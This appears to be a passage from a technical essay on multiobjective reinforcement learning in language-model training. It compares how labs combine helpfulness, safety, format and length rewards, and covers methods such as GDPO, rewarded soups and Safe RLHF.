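Wind farms also have several objectives, so that can't be the whole difference. Running the turbines for maximum power wears them out sooner. Hayes and colleagues would prefer operators to see a range of strategies, but they report that engineers often use a weighted sum of power and wear, with weights based on the operators' experience. A likely reason is that the same company sells the power and pays for the repairs, so it can compare the two in money. With a reservoir, the farmers gain from a full lake and the people on the shore bear the risk, so neither group has much reason to accept a weight that an engineer chose.

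Self-driving cars affect even more groups, including pedestrians, passengers and regulators, but these groups had no part in choosing the policies that Knox and colleagues reviewed. The important factor seems to be whether the people affected have a say in the decision and enough time to use it. A dam's operating rules can stay in force for years, so it is reasonable to spend a few months on meetings about them, and the meetings are more useful if everyone can see the alternatives. Roy's thesis is consistent with this, as it uses constraints to specify an agent's behaviour but takes a multiobjective approach to designing drug molecules, where the aim is to explore the whole range of candidates.

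Most reinforcement learning research uses neither a committee nor a tuned reward. As Roy notes, most researchers report results on established benchmarks, whose rewards somebody else has already written. These substitutes therefore can't explain why such researchers ignore vector rewards. They better explain why engineers who build applications do. They also apply when a user wants only one policy, a case that the amount of computation needed for many policies can't explain. The surveys show that these engineers tune their rewards, but nobody asked them whether they had considered a multiobjective method first.

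## Several reward signals in the training of language models

Chatbots are probably the most widely used products of reinforcement learning, and their developers want answers that are correct, helpful, harmless, in the right format, and no longer than necessary. Most of the laboratories that publish their methods still combine these objectives into one number, even though language models seem an obvious use for multiobjective methods.

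A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token by training on an enormous amount of text. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and each token is an action. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. If a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the reward is based on that check. Otherwise it comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's judgements (or another model's) to predict how good an answer is. When the judgements come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

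### From separate scores to one reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes the process in detail. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Fixed rules checked the reasoning problems. A further reward measured the share of words in the target language, because the model tended to mix languages. The final reward was a plain sum:

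$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the results easier to read. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the answer got only that score, so the two scores were never added together. The balance between them must therefore depend partly on how many prompts of each kind the developers included, which acts like an unstated weight.

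*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports the weight given to each reward signal. An answer in the wrong format gets 0. An answer in the right format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if it is correct and 0.1 if it keeps to one language, and it can lose up to 0.1 for length. Without a length penalty, a correctly formatted answer that is right but mixes English and Russian therefore scores 1.0, while a wrong one entirely in French scores 0.2. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) uses a similar sum for agents that search the web, and *DR Tulu* (2025) combines weighted items from a marking scheme written for each question.

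OpenAI multiplies instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that went into GPT-5. One reward model scores helpfulness, $h$, and another scores safety, $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

If the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, a clearly unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, and so does a safe but useless one. For the earlier policies A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), the products are 0, 0 and 16, so this method selects C, the compromise that no weighted sum can select. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, the new training made answers safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But the comparison was with a model trained to refuse, so it doesn't show that a product works better than a sum.

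*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) takes the smallest of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and variety, so the combined score is a pass only if all three are.

Non-linear formulas cause almost no trouble in training language models, though they cause a lot for ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which collect rewards over many steps. A language model gets a single reward at the end, so there are no step-by-step scores that have to add up and no earlier rewards to remember. A developer can apply any formula to the finished answer's scores and give the result to a standard algorithm. This works as long as every answer is judged separately (the ESR criterion), which is surely the natural choice for harmful answers. A developer with an unusual preference therefore has less need of a multiobjective algorithm than a robot's designer would.

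### Training specialists separately

Some laboratories now avoid mixing all the rewards in one training run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped its mixed stage. It trains specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own rewards, and then trains one student model to imitate more than ten of them. The student writes its own answers and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

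where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of specialist $E_i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. So there is still a weighted sum, but of teachers. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance that often follows from mixed training.

The chipmaker NVIDIA moved the same way during 2026. In April, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described one training stage for checkable rewards, another for software engineering and a last one for human feedback. By October, the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) was learning from specialists as well. Some abilities peaked within a few steps and then declined, so NVIDIA split the process into two parts with different mixes of prompts. The specialist in human preferences supplied 20% in the first and 30% in the second.

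This divides the work by type of prompt. It should help when mathematics and conversation compete for capacity in one network, the kind of conflict that multi-task researchers study. It can't settle a conflict inside a single answer, such as how much detail to give about a dangerous chemical, so the specialist's reward still needs a formula for combining competing goals. NVIDIA's video specialist, for example, loses up to 5% of its reward for long reasoning, but only when the answer is correct.

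### Information lost in the sum

Most of these laboratories use some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages answer $j$. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then apply the formula.

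*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, points out that adding rewards together before normalizing them can erase differences between answers. Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. An answer that meets both objectives is therefore reinforced no more than an answer that meets one.

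Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately and add the results, which they call group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO):

| Rewards of the two answers | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

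The arithmetic in the first two rows is right, but one of the paper's other examples fails. Liu and colleagues consider three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO learns nothing either.

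The loss in the table also has less to do with having several objectives than it seems, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of a single reward too. A single reward of 0 or 1 gives the same advantages as a single reward of 0 or 100. Mistral had already stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation in 2025, and without that step the two cases in the table have different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1.

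Adding the rewards before rescaling them loses information that rescaling cannot restore. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, gives a short proof that GRPO treats any two answers with the same weighted total identically. A correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer of the right length may both total 1. GDPO can distinguish them, but only by changing the rewards' relative weights. It divides each reward by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which amounts to a weighted sum with weights of $1/\sigma_i$, recalculated for every prompt. If one answer in 16 is correct and half are short enough, correctness counts about twice as much as length. The same is true if 15 in 16 are correct, which is harder to justify. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls GDPO "a form of implicit reward weighting".

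### How much the remedy helps

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and the model never learned the format.

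They then trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
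| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than GRPO every time. It was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. That is a good record, though the paper's phrase "consistently outperforms" slightly overstates it. The largest gain over GRPO is 6.3 points, although the paper's text also gives it as 6.7. All three models ended up less accurate on AIME than they started, but their answers became much shorter.

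For the 7B model, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. The share of overlong answers rose clearly only at 0.25. The model learned to control length first, whatever the weight, because length is so much easier to learn than mathematics.

Giving the model the length reward only if the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the starting point, and 12.3% of answers went over the length limit. With GRPO, the same formula gave 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of answers went over the limit. The weights also had a more predictable effect under this condition. For a correctness score $c$ and a length score $l$, the combined reward is $c + c\,l$, which is not a weighted sum of the two.

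Other researchers soon used GDPO, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). They also found limitations. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that act as caregivers, warns that a high enough score for reaching the goal can outweigh a safety violation, so an agent that scores 8 and breaks a safety rule may be rewarded more than one that scores 5 safely. *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training because some rewards stop improving long before others. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between the rewards but does not claim that this always improves on GDPO. NVIDIA's own October report names GRPO as the algorithm for five of its specialist models.

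### Models that offer a choice

All of these methods produce one model with one trade-off. Researchers have also adapted the multi-policy idea, and the simplest version is *Rewarded soups* (2023), by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues. They make a copy of a pretrained model for each objective and train each copy on its own reward. A network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and they average the lists:

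$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

A user who cares mostly about helpfulness might average the copies' parameters with a weight of 0.7 for the helpful copy and 0.3 for the harmless one. The copies can be averaged because they have a common starting point, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. With four objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, an outer-loop method needs 286 training runs, one for each weighting, while a soup needs four, one for each objective. Ramé and colleagues report that the mixtures came close to the Pareto front on several large tasks.

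DeepSeek says averaging parameters often makes a model worse, and it uses imitation instead. But it was merging skills, so its experience isn't a direct test of merging preferences.

Another approach is to give the weights to the model as an input, as envelope Q-learning does for simpler agents, so that one network covers every trade-off. In 2024, Kaiwen Wang and colleagues did this with three objectives for a model that summarises text. *One Model for All* (2026) continues this line of work. The closest example in a major product may be the three reasoning modes in DeepSeek-V4. The company trained specialist models with different penalties for length, then combined them in one model, so a user can choose a quick answer or a slow, careful one. The modes are a small set of policies for different trade-offs, although DeepSeek doesn't describe them that way.

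Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model without a reward model, by making the answer that people preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. A 2024 multiobjective version applies DPO to one objective and uses reward models for the others to adjust how large the gap in likelihood between the two answers should be. Its main advantage over optimising a weighted sum of rewards is simpler and more stable training, but each set of weights still needs its own run.

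He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, returned to reinforcement learning with a fast way to find an update that suits all the objectives. They tested it on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters and proved that it converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective. The proof doesn't determine which trade-off the method reaches, so a user who wanted a balanced model might get one that favors some objectives over others.

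### Safe RLHF

The best-known constrained method is *Safe RLHF* (2023). People judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful, so they do not have to decide whether a helpful but dangerous answer is "better" overall. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model and a cost model, then maximise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. They enforce the limit with the Lagrangian method described earlier, which adjusts the penalty automatically, so they do not have to guess a weight. According to *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025), the approach has reduced harmful answers more than standard RLHF in experiments, with little loss of helpfulness.

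The training enforces the limit only on average, though ideally every answer would stay under it. Suppose the limit is 0. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 each and one terrible answer has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit.

Later work has mostly tried to refine Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two more successors, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem without reinforcement learning. The paper's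 own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text, which would let an operator change the limit without retraining.

### People who disagree

A company can choose a weight for answer length without upsetting many people, but one setting is harder to defend for questions on which users hold different values. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that vector rewards have most to offer on such questions. An ordinary reward model learns from everyone's pooled judgements, so it may represent the average view and neglect minorities.

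They suggest two ways to use the vector. Each entry can stand for a value, such as personal freedom or social harmony, and users can then pick the policy that suits them. Or each entry can stand for a person or group, with a utility function that treats them fairly. One such function sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_d$$

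where $v_1^{\uparrow}$ is the lowest score. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a policy worth (10, 0) to two groups scores 2 and a policy worth (4, 4) scores 4. A plain sum would prefer the first.

In 2024, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues knew of no agent that handled different values and different people together. They also noted that the most suitable collection of human judgements, PRISM, was entirely in English and came from online workers, and that one standard theory lists ten human values, more objectives than most multiobjective algorithms can handle efficiently.

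Two other factors probably matter as much to a company. Users who can lower the weight on safety may do so for bad reasons, so developers have reason to control that weight themselves. Users can also already steer a language model, unlike a reservoir controller, with written requests, such as for a shorter answer or one from a particular point of view. Even DeepSeek's most thorough reasoning mode relies partly on a written instruction at the start of the prompt. Developers therefore have less reason to train for many trade-offs, though nobody seems to have measured how well written requests replace such training.

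### New work or old methods renamed?

One rough test is whether these papers cite the earlier literature. The reference list of *GDPO* has 45 entries, including a few duplicates. It includes Safe RLHF and a paper related to rewarded soups, but nothing from multiobjective reinforcement learning before language models. It also omits *MO-GRPO* (2025), which four months earlier had proposed normalising each objective separately. That paper found that GRPO tends to ignore rewards that vary little, and that in a translation task the model's translations became more readable but less accurate. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had already written about the underlying problem of objectives on different scales in 2020.

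Papers that call their subject "multi-objective" are more likely to cite the older work on multiobjective reinforcement learning. He and Maghsudi cite Roijers, Felten, and Van Moffaert and Nowé. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites Lu, Herman and Yu's work on convexity, and *One Model for All* cites prediction-guided search. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) cites a theoretical paper from the field. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) draws on multi-task learning, including the reply by Hu and colleagues. Papers on "multi-reward" training have begun to form their own literature, and *ORPG* (2026) cites GDPO and two other such methods from the same year. These few papers are not a proper sample, but they suggest that researchers find the older field when they search for its name.

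A count of titles containing "multi-objective" would miss *GDPO* as well, although the algorithm keeps its rewards separate until it updates the model, which by a strict definition is learning from a vector reward. Language models have therefore made explicit work on several objectives much more common than the old estimate of 1% suggests, at least in this application. Of the field's ideas, learning many policies and letting someone else choose among them has spread least. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* calls for more flexible methods that suit individual users, and for a shared benchmark to compare them.
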